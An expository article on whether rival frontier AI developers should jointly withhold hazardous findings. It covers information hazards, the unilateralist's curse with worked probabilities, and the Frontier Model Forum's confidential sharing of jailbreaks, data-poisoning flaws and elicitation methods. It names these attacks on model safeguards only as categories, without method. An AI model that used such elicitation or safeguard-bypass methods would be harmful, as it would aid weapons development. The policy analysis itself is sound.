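# Coordination among rival AI developers on withholding hazardous findings

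## Hazardous findings and the choices a developer has

A hazardous finding is a result, method or fact that could help other people cause serious harm. Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes make such findings, such as how to extract weapons knowledge from a model or how to bypass the safeguards that every firm uses. Because rival firms build similar models from similar research, several of them may hold the same finding at once. It then stays secret only while all of them withhold it.

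In a hypothetical case, six firms each sell access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. During safety testing, any of them may find a way of prompting that makes a model much more useful to someone building a biological weapon. The method takes little skill to copy and works about equally well on all six firms' models. Two firms have already found it, neither knows that the other has, and the remaining four could find it any week. If one of the six then describes the method in a paper, the other firms protect nobody by keeping it secret.

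### What makes a finding hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the six-firm case, the exact wording of the prompts would be what Bostrom calls a data hazard. The general idea behind the prompts would be an idea hazard, since a reader with enough background could work out the wording from it. Even a news story about methods already in the open literature could be an attention hazard, because it could show an adversary which of many options to try.

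Bostrom's paper defines an information hazard only by its harms and leaves aside how they compare with the benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a usable set of questions for that comparison. The questions about attackers are whether they would have got the finding anyway and whether they could apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, along with whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. The attackers who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but unable to have discovered it themselves. In the six-firm case, that might be a hostile biology graduate who can copy a prompt but would never have devised it. A state weapons programme with its own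 AI researchers gains less.

### Five kinds of finding

Some findings are methods for eliciting a dangerous capability, which means bringing out knowledge or skill that a model has but does not readily show. Examples include the six firms' prompting method, extra training on a narrow subject, and software that lets a model use tools. Anyone with sufficient access to a model can use such a method. Those who can use it for defense are mostly developers and government testers, who would otherwise underestimate how dangerous a model is. The capability is in the model itself, so no ordinary patch can remove it. A developer can filter its own service's answers or retrain the model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

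Experts disagree about how widely to share elicitation methods. The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety and security, has proposed three tiers for reporting biological safety tests: public, shared among trusted networks that include rival developers and governments, and private. Its brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, puts the details of elicitation methods in the trusted-network tier, although many experts argued for publishing them. One compromise in the brief is to publish how many hours testers spent on elicitation but withhold the details of their methods.

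Attacks on safeguards, by contrast, get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, without adding to what the model can do. Almost anyone can use one, since the whole attack may be a piece of text. The main defender is the model's developer, who can usually do something about the attack by retraining the model or adding a filter. The FMF brief therefore limits the specifics of a vulnerability to those who need them until a patch is in place, or for a preset time such as 12 months. An attack that works on all six firms' models is harder to deal with, because each firm has to fix its own model and publication isn't safe until the slowest firm has finished.

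AI developers also find flaws in other people's software and ciphers, which anyone from petty criminals to intelligence services might exploit. The defenders are the people who maintain the software, and a complete fix normally exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, which is why the case for disclosure is stronger in computer security than in most fields. AI has weakened that argument somewhat. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), by 2 November 2026 the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. That share will rise, since some of the reports were only days old, but developers are clearly finding flaws faster than maintainers are repairing them. Replacing a cipher takes even longer, since everyone who relies on it has to move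 to another.

A training method that makes models much better at something dangerous is useful mainly to organisations with computing power and engineers: rival developers, states, and perhaps a well-funded group working from an open-weight model. Defenders get little from it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. There is also no fix to wait for, so an agreement to stay silent "until the patch" has no natural end date. Training methods also have commercial value, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell caution from ordinary trade secrecy. The FMF brief cites both misuse and proprietary interest as grounds for keeping specific training data private.

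The last kind of hazardous finding is the bare fact that something is possible. Only adversaries who could do the remaining work themselves can use it, but those are the most capable ones. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, whose demonstration showed other states that the effort could succeed. Defenders can also use the fact, since it gives them a reason to start preparing. There is nothing to patch, and a firm may reveal the fact without publishing anything, for instance by releasing a product that could not exist if the fact were false.

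One discovery can fall into several of these categories. The six firms' prompts are an elicitation method, and the fact that such a prompting method exists is a separate finding, so a firm can release one and withhold the other.

### From full publication to silence

Full publication is the most open choice, and it carries the least risk when nobody yet relies on the affected system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk, but according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the company shared the work with the US government and industry partners before publishing it.

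A developer can instead publish with the details removed. Google did this in March 2026 with a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth of the earlier figure. Google withheld the circuits for the attack and released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic construction that lets others verify a claim without learning how it works. This showed owners of vulnerable systems how urgently they had to move to new ciphers without giving attackers instructions. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same.

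Microsoft both delayed publication and withheld details. Its researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rework toxins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, followed by the release of patches and then a paper. This was an embargo, an agreement to keep a finding secret until a set date or event, usually the release of a fix. Microsoft gave the most sensitive data and code to a non-profit whose expert committee vets each request for access. The government agencies and biosecurity experts it consulted had disagreed about how much to publish, and some wanted everything published so that others could build on the work. The fix was partial. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* put average detection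 after the upgrades at 72%, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught, but some suppliers did not screen orders at all.

A more secretive option is for a firm to tell its rivals in confidence. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share information this way about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

A developer can also tell only a government about a hazardous finding. Developers' promises to do this tend to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The reviewers note that the developer would decide what to share, and they score it 50% on sharing test results with relevant parties.

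Finally, a firm can tell no one. That may be the safest course for a training method with no defensive use, but it is also the easiest for a firm that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks unless a legal safe harbour protects them from liability for specified conduct.

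Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a check on self-serving secrecy. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would record who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, what could reduce the risk, how much to release, and when to review the decision. A public log would show that a restriction exists and what category of material it covers. Navaie holds that such an entry lets others challenge the decision without defeating the restriction. That seems right for a software flaw but doubtful for the prompting method, because a log entry from a well-known laboratory might be the only hint a capable reader needs.

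### Sharing inside, silence outside

Joint withholding means that several firms with the same finding, or the same kind of finding, all keep it from the public. In its useful form, the firms combine two of the choices above by telling one another and telling nobody else, though firms can make either choice without the other.

If the two firms that have the prompting method both stay silent, even with each other, the public learns nothing. But the other four firms keep selling access to models they have not defended against it, and each finder may believe that it alone decides whether the method becomes public. If one finder instead tells the other five in confidence and publishes a month later, the firms have shared the finding but have not withheld it from the public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's public description of its agreement, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and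 Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security. The description mentions no duty that would prevent the finder from publishing.

Sharing also makes a finding harder to keep secret. A developer that tells five rivals about a method helps them defend their models, but up to five more developers then know the method, including some that might never have found it themselves.

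### How a secret gets out

A group of firms is no more likely to keep a secret than its least careful member. If five of the six firms are certain to stay silent for a year and the sixth has a 50% chance of doing so, the secret has a 50% chance of lasting the year. If each firm instead has a 95% chance of staying silent, and the chances are independent, the secret has about a 74% chance.

A firm may break the silence out of honest disagreement. It may look at the same facts as its rivals, wish the public equally well, and conclude that defenders need the finding. Google's quantum work shows how easily such disagreement arises, even within a single project. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, had published similar ones before, on the view that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires. This time there was pushback, and the zero-knowledge proof was the compromise. In *The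 French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) later judged that the drawbacks of that approach outweighed its benefits and concluded, "We should just publish openly." When several firms decide independently, the one most optimistic about publication decides for all of them, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

A self-interested firm may agree that silence is best for everyone and still defect, which means breaking an agreement or norm of silence by publishing the finding or using it for gain. Publication brings credit and attention, but private use can bring more. A firm that has promised to withhold a hazardous training method could use it to build its next model, and its rivals might not find out for months, if ever. Better arguments may persuade a firm that honestly disagrees, but they will do little to stop one that already accepts them and profits from defecting.

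The third danger is rediscovery, when someone else finds the same thing independently, which can happen even if every holder keeps the secret. Two months after Google published its proof, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, posted circuits that needed similar resources. He had worked from Google's earlier papers. One of them, on an unrelated algorithm, explained a more efficient way to multiply, and multiplication is also the step that uses the most resources in the withheld attack. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," as Gidney puts it. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) was reporting circuits from an open challenge that needed fewer resources than either Google's or Schrottenloher's, though the methods of counting differ somewhat.

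Google had announced that a better attack existed, and Gidney thinks the announcement itself drew people to the problem and assured them of an answer. So the details stayed secret for two months after a public hint, and complete silence might have kept them secret for longer. Secrecy would still have depended on people outside the company. An agreement among six firms binds only those six, so it would not have bound Schrottenloher.

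Firms sometimes reason that they should publish a finding at once because another group will soon rediscover and publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because, if every group follows it, their expectations about each other become self-fulfilling. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

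## How one firm's decision to publish defeats the others' restraint

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that the unilateralist's curse leads to too much publication even when every firm wants only what is best for the world.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" adapts a result from auction theory. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins. That bidder has probably overestimated the value and so overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the firm most optimistic about publishing a hazardous finding will publish it even if the others hold back, but the harm falls on everyone.

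### How the odds worsen as more firms can publish

Let V* be the true value of publishing a finding, with help to defenders counted as a gain and help to attackers as a loss. Nobody knows V*, but each of N firms estimates it as V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A firm publishes if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so the finding ought to stay secret. A firm then publishes by mistake only if its error is big enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means that d is greater than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that a given firm makes this mistake is

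p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of the N firms makes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so that the harm from publishing is about as large as a firm's typical error. Since F(1) is about 0.84, each firm has an 84% chance of correctly holding back and a 16% chance of publishing. With four firms, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so someone publishes about half the time. That rises to 65% with six firms and 82% with ten.

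No firm in this example is reckless or biased. The six estimates average about −1, which is correct, but the highest is typically about +0.27, and it determines whether the finding is published. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, while the most extreme juror gets further from the truth.

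Publication becomes much less likely as the harm grows. With six firms, the chance that at least one publishes is 89% when V* is −0.5, 13% when it is −2, and below 1% when it is −3. So the curse mostly concerns findings whose harm is open to argument. Six well-meaning firms would probably not publish complete instructions for a pandemic virus through honest error. One of them is more likely to publish the prompting method in the six-firm case, because some people at some firms will think that defenders need it.

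The opposite mistake, withholding a finding that would do good if published, is rare. If V* is +1, the finding stays secret only if all six firms err on the side of caution, which happens about once in 60,000 cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as the flipside of the curse: if a single state solves AI alignment and shares its solution, other states will probably adopt it.

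N is the number of parties able to publish, which can exceed the number who know about each other. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending the secrecy was worthwhile even though it would help countries that wanted the bomb.

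In the six-firm case, only two firms have the prompting method so far. With V* at −1, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 29%, and it rises towards 65% as the other four find the method. More than six parties may be able to release it, since an employee who disagrees with management can also leak it.

The basic model also gives each firm only one decision, whereas a real firm can reconsider. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and resolved to tell no one. After war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account triggered Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Each time a firm reconsiders its silence, it risks wrongly deciding to disclose, and it can reverse a decision to stay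 silent but not a disclosure.

Firms can also disagree about when to publish, and then the firm that wants to publish earliest sets the date. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, points out that being first to act is evidence of acting too early. By the same reasoning, a firm that wants to end an embargo months before any rival should suspect it has misjudged the date.

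### When every firm makes the same mistake

The figures above assume that each firm's error is independent of the others'. At the opposite extreme, all firms share one error, perhaps because they rely on the same mistaken study, and either every firm publishes or none does. With V* at −1, the chance of publication is then 16% whether there is one firm or sixty, so the curse disappears.

Partly correlated errors reduce the risk that some firm will publish, but leave it well above the risk from a single firm. If the errors of any two firms have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of six publishes is about 45%, compared with 65% if errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.8, it is still about 32%, twice the figure for a single firm.

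Rival AI laboratories may make similar mistakes because they read the same papers, test similar models and, perhaps increasingly, ask those models for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been resolved. The models' errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Neither study covered decisions about disclosure, but six firms that each consult a model about whether to publish could easily get the same bad advice.

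The firms have long disagreed about openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Mistral as strongly committed to open-weight models and Meta as the most consistent supporter of them among the major US developers, while Anthropic keeps its models closed. Some of that difference is commercial, so it does not clearly show honest disagreement.

Firms could easily disagree in good faith about whether to publish a hazardous finding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) modelled four ways of releasing an AI model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders access first in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Changing only the assumption about how much defenders gain from broad access moved the share for safeguarded open weights from 26.8% to 60.4%. The study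 concerns whole models, and a hazardous finding is narrower, but firms would have to guess at many of the same quantities.

Rival laboratories probably make similar errors about technical facts, such as how much a method helps a novice, but more independent errors when weighing defenders' gains against attackers'. A decision to publish depends on both judgments. A correlation of about a half between the laboratories' errors seems a reasonable guess, and at that level the unilateralist's curse keeps most of the strength it would have if the errors were independent.

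Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same misleading evidence, so adding jurors doesn't help. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 100%. If six laboratories all rely on one flawed estimate of how useful a method is to terrorists, their unanimous vote is little more informative than one laboratory's opinion.

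### Pooling evidence

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone by just enough to remove the group's bias. They consider three ways to do this: pooling evidence, setting a higher bar for acting alone, and deferring to the group.

In theory, pooling is the most effective approach. If the six firms in the worked example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to 0.7%, because independent errors mostly cancel out.

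To pool their judgments, firms must disclose the finding to each other, and whether to disclose it may be what is in dispute. A firm cannot get an informed opinion on whether to reveal a prompting method without revealing much of it to the people it asks. It also may not know whom to ask. The two firms that have found the method don't know about each other, and either one could reveal the secret by asking a rival whether it has found the method too.

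Pooling evidence also increases the number of firms that can publish. If the two finders tell the other four, and everyone's judgements remain as independent as before, the chance that someone publishes rises from 29% to 65%. Discussion would normally bring the estimates closer together, so the true figure should be lower. But Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often persist after a thorough briefing and long discussion. Firms that want to pool evidence should therefore agree on how they will decide whether to publish before sharing any.

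Developers could share less than the whole finding. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing even test results between competitors could encourage them to behave less responsibly. Among other policies, it suggests that developers tell one another when a model has passed a dangerous-capability threshold. Such a report reveals much less than an elicitation method does, but it also gives rivals much less to go on in deciding whether to publish the method.

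A firm can reduce some errors without its rivals' help. In an example from the essay on AI welfare campaigning, ten organisations each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful action, so the chance that none of them acts is about 35%. If internal and external critics challenged each proposal and cut the error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. A firm with a hazardous finding can provide the internal criticism by assigning staff to argue against publication, and it may need to, since people tend to overrate their own ideas.

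### A higher bar for acting alone

A firm that cannot consult the others can still adopt a rule of publishing only when its estimate of V* is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold, assuming that V* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and that each estimate adds independent noise with the same variance. They also assume that every actor knows these facts and the number of actors, and that all follow the same rule. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Extending the calculation to six actors gives about 1.2.

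The threshold rises because a firm's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. So the firm should ask what publication would be worth if all the others had considered publishing and decided against it. Their silence would be evidence that the firm is too optimistic, and that evidence gets stronger as the number of other firms grows.

With four firms and V* at −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of a wrongful publication from 50% to 9%. But it also makes the firms more likely to withhold a finding they should release. If V* is +1, at least one of the four firms publishes 94% of the time under the stricter rule, compared with more than 99.9% without it.

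*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a game-theoretic post, points out that if every firm takes its rivals' silence as a sign that publishing is a mistake, and so stays silent whatever it thinks, that silence is no longer evidence of what the rivals think. Each firm then has reason to go back to its own judgement. When firms receive only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of publishing, the stable solution is for a firm with a favourable impression to publish some of the time, at random.

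The post's example has 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would appear about 99% of the time. In the stable solution, each actor with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of roughly 15%, and the harmful paper appears about 43% of the time. A majority vote would get the answer wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful reasoning by isolated firms therefore helps, but a joint decision works much better.

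Evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. The post cites an experiment in which individual jurors responded to the strategic logic of unanimity, and a study of US federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational. The essay on AI welfare campaigning cites contrary evidence that people from fields including AI research, policy, medicine and law reasoned in ways that make the curse more likely.

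A more basic obstacle for hazardous findings is that the threshold depends on how many developers have the finding, which is usually secret too. Each of the two firms with the prompting method may believe it is the only one. A firm that believes this will see no reason to use a threshold above zero, however well it understands the theory. It would do better to assume that at least one rival already has the method.

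### Letting the group decide

The remaining remedy lets each firm keep its own opinion but not act on it, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as their example of letting the tallest person decide, which removes the group's bias because only that person's error affects the outcome. For six firms with V* at −1, any rule that gives the decision to one firm in this way cuts the chance of a wrongful publication from 65% to 16%.

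Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prefer deference to existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. National law is a weak basis for deference when the firms are in different countries, because one country may allow publication that the others forbid. A vote is better in principle, but voters need to know what they are voting on, which raises the same problem as pooling information. If the finding is too dangerous to describe to outsiders, only the firms that already hold it can judge it. The 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* suggests that insiders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret.

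A vote among the firms that hold the finding may also be skewed. Some firms might lack it because they thought the research was a bad idea and never did it, and leaving them out favours the enthusiasts. Another firm might want a vote but intend to publish whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case with five countries and see grounds for excluding the one that won't be bound, but excluding a firm from the vote would not stop it from publishing.

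When firms cannot communicate, each could follow a rule of publishing only if it believes that most of the others would approve. This rule works well if firms can predict one another's views and less well if they assume that everyone agrees with them. Still, a firm that knows it is unusually keen on openness can correct for that.

### When one firm can block publication

Giving every firm a veto creates the opposite problem, by the same mathematics. Suppose the six firms agree to publish the prompting method only if all consent, and that publication would do good, with V* at +1. Each firm has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, so the chance that at least one objects is 65%. The most pessimistic firm then decides for everyone, and the method stays secret. Small developers and users of open-weight models, who have no say in the decision, never learn that they need to defend against it.

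Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest disagreement about the common good. Davis (2020) makes the same point about censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, arguing that a group is exposed to the errors of any one person who can block something on its behalf.

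Economists had worked out the underlying trade-off decades earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares two rules for a pair of reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. If either reviewer can approve the project alone, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p). If both must approve, the probability is p². When each reviewer approves 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, the first rule accepts 97% of the good projects and 29% of the bad, while the second accepts only 71% of the good but under 3% of the bad.

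Applied to six firms with independent errors, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful finding gets out (V* = −1) | Useful finding stays secret (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm may publish | 65% | almost never |
| Any firm may publish, but only if its estimate is above 1.2 | 8% | 4% |
| One chosen firm decides | 16% | 16% |
| Four of the six must agree | 0.7% | 5% |
| Firms average their estimates | 0.7% | 0.7% |
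| All six must agree | almost never | 65% |

The best rule depends on what the firms most fear. If a leak could cause a catastrophe and secrecy would only slow some defensive work, giving every firm a veto over publication may be justified. A veto looks much worse when many outsiders need to know about an attack to defend against it. Requiring four votes out of six does well in both cases.

If all six firms made exactly the same error, most of these rules would give 16% in both columns of the table, because it would no longer matter who decides. But the stricter threshold would keep 58% of useful findings secret. Firms that adopt a stricter threshold because they assume their rivals' errors are independent will be too cautious if the errors are shared.

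### Is unilateral action really a problem?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but questions how often it matters, because institutions already deal with many situations where it could arise. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, even if rival researchers would not, because later stages exist to catch side effects. Markets benefit when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. A single city is unlikely to start a project to cool the whole planet against the world's wishes, because governments usually negotiate such matters at length.

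The argument is persuasive for drugs, but once a hazardous finding such as a prompting method is online, there is no later stage equivalent to a clinical trial. Armstrong himself says that rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies need extra caution, and that future AI involves all three. He adds that forecasts of rare disasters depend heavily on models because there is so little data, so different actors reach very different conclusions. In the formula, this means the errors are large, so a finding has to be much more harmful before every firm can be trusted to recognize the harm.

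David Hornbein gives a more hostile reply in his forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020). He argues that people already face too many pressures to conform, including group loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that a general principle of conformity would add another. Hornbein lists people whose unilateral acts did great good, such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. He allows that weapons technology is an exception, but says the dangers there are widely understood and altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor."

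Hornbein is partly right about weapons, since six firms in the model almost never publish something obviously terrible. But the *Progressive* case involved weapons technology, a well-understood danger, and people who thought they were serving the public. Many AI findings are also harder to classify than a bomb design. Even close colleagues can disagree about disclosure, as those at Google did over the quantum attack. Hornbein's advice to argue from specific harms is sound, but it works best when firms can discuss those harms with each other, and secrecy makes that difficult.

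Agreement is strong evidence only if people reached their views independently, and one commenter on the post worried that a norm against unilateral action could discourage independent thinking. The commenter suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. For AI firms, that would mean recording each firm's judgement before any discussion begins.

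Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it throughout history. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed that the US military position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them.

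They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse usefully counteracted that deference. The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky, having made what amounted to one large bet on science and innovation and won it.

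These replies have different implications. If past mavericks were lucky, firms should follow the principle now. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, removing the curse alone could make things worse, so firms would first need to know whether that deference is still excessive. In AI, that seems to depend on the finding. Firms already keep training methods private as trade secrets, so a norm of silence would add little protection and might hide things the public should know. People who discover attacks on safeguards, however, gain attention for them, which creates pressure to publish.

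The working paper also contains an objection that the published article omits: rules that help groups act together help bad groups too. Society is better off when the members of a criminal cartel find it hard to cooperate, even if they sincerely believe the cartel serves the common good. Six dominant AI firms are not a criminal cartel, but they could use a norm of joint silence to hide a danger that embarrasses all of them, and the public would then want one of them to break ranks. This is a strong reason not to let the firms be the only voters, and a reason to limit any norm of silence to details that would help an attacker, leaving firms free to say that a danger exists.

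These arguments assume that the firms are trying to do good. The working paper notes that self-interest creates a separate problem, because what benefits an actor may harm everyone else, and the actor may also overestimate its own gain. In the model, a modest commercial benefit, worth an extra 0.5 to each firm that publishes, raises the chance that a given firm publishes a finding with V* at −1 from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of six does so from 65% to 89%. Better evidence would not remove the gap between a firm's interest and everyone else's, and a firm that gains from publishing has a reason to ignore both the higher threshold and a vote it has lost.

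## How the Frontier Model Forum passes findings between rivals

Rival firms that want to pool their judgement about a hazardous finding need a private way to share it, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs a channel for this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023 with a mandate to build such a channel, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The firms' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what rivals could share and what legal protection they needed. All six firms had signed the resulting agreement by late March 2025.

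The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders know about it mainly from three Frontier Model Forum (FMF) documents: the 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*; a February 2026 progress update; and a May 2026 issue brief on information sharing. These are fairly clear about what firms may share and what recipients may do with it, but much vaguer about how firms pass findings to each other.

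### What a finding must be about

A finding has to fit one of three categories. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" covers ways to compromise a frontier model, such as jailbreaks (attacks on a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). "Threats" covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and what technical traces they leave. "Capabilities of concern" covers anything a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's examples are weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and model autonomy.

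The prompting method in the six-firm case would qualify as evidence of a capability of concern because it elicits help with biological weapons. If it also gets past a model's safeguards, it is a vulnerability too.

Some other hazardous findings don't fit the Forum's categories well. The vulnerability category concerns flaws in AI models, so it would not cover a flaw that a model discovers in a web browser or a cipher. A firm could tell its rivals that its model can find such flaws, because that is an offensive hacking capability, but the categories give it no obvious reason to share the flaw itself.

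It is less clear whether the channel covers training methods. A firm could report that its latest model has a dangerous skill without saying how the model acquired it, and the FMF stresses that the channel protects members' intellectual property. Leaving out the method may even be safest, since it has little defensive use.

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the categories narrow. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams building defences and gives them information they can act on. It says a vague mandate leads firms to send each other too much low-value material, while important findings get missed because nobody is responsible for receiving them.

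### Who receives a finding and what they may do with it

The FMF has limited sharing under the agreement to its six members. It has not disclosed whether every member receives every finding, whether the finder can choose the recipients, or how many people at each firm see the material. Before the agreement, the FMF helped researchers notify their counterparts at other firms, so findings may still pass between small specialist teams. But outsiders cannot estimate how many people learn of a finding this way, and any of them could leak it.

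Suppose that one of the two firms with the prompting method submits it. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, which between them would allow a recipient to do most of what a defender would want. It could:

- test its own models with the method and fix the weaknesses it finds;
- train its models to resist the method, if necessary on artificial examples made for the purpose;
- build filters against the method and monitor its service for users who try it;
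- prepare for an incident and update its internal safety policies;
- use the method in safety research.

The list contains no commercial uses, so it seems a recipient may not use what it learns to make a more capable product. This addresses one of the main ways a firm could defect. How much protection it gives probably depends on the finding. A firm can keep a file of jailbreaks with its safety team and record who opens it. But if a rival reports that its model has acquired a dangerous skill, the recipient's researchers learn that the skill is attainable. That may influence what they try next, even if they mean to follow the rules, and nobody outside the firm could easily tell.

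Safety research is the loosest of the permitted uses, because researchers normally publish their work. The list of uses does not make clear whether a recipient may publish a rival's finding, but the FMF describes the exchange as confidential, so doing so presumably requires permission.

### What the firms have exchanged

In the earliest exchanges, before the members signed, the FMF arranged briefings on lessons from their published work, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. The briefings gave the firms practice in notifying one another, but because the work was already public, they did not test whether six rivals could keep a finding secret.

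Members later exchanged more sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that they shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a description of one attack because a firm can run the whole collection against its own models and see which attacks succeed. An attacker could run it too, which is a good reason to share it in confidence.

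The FMF also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads between cells might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The resources cover biological and cyber risks, and include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. By May 2026 the FMF was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them.

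The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures on the exchange. Outsiders do not know how many findings the firms have shared, how many led to a fix, or whether all six firms contribute. One or two could be supplying nearly everything. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its work up to the end of July 2026, includes no audit of the exchange, and no outside count or audit is public.

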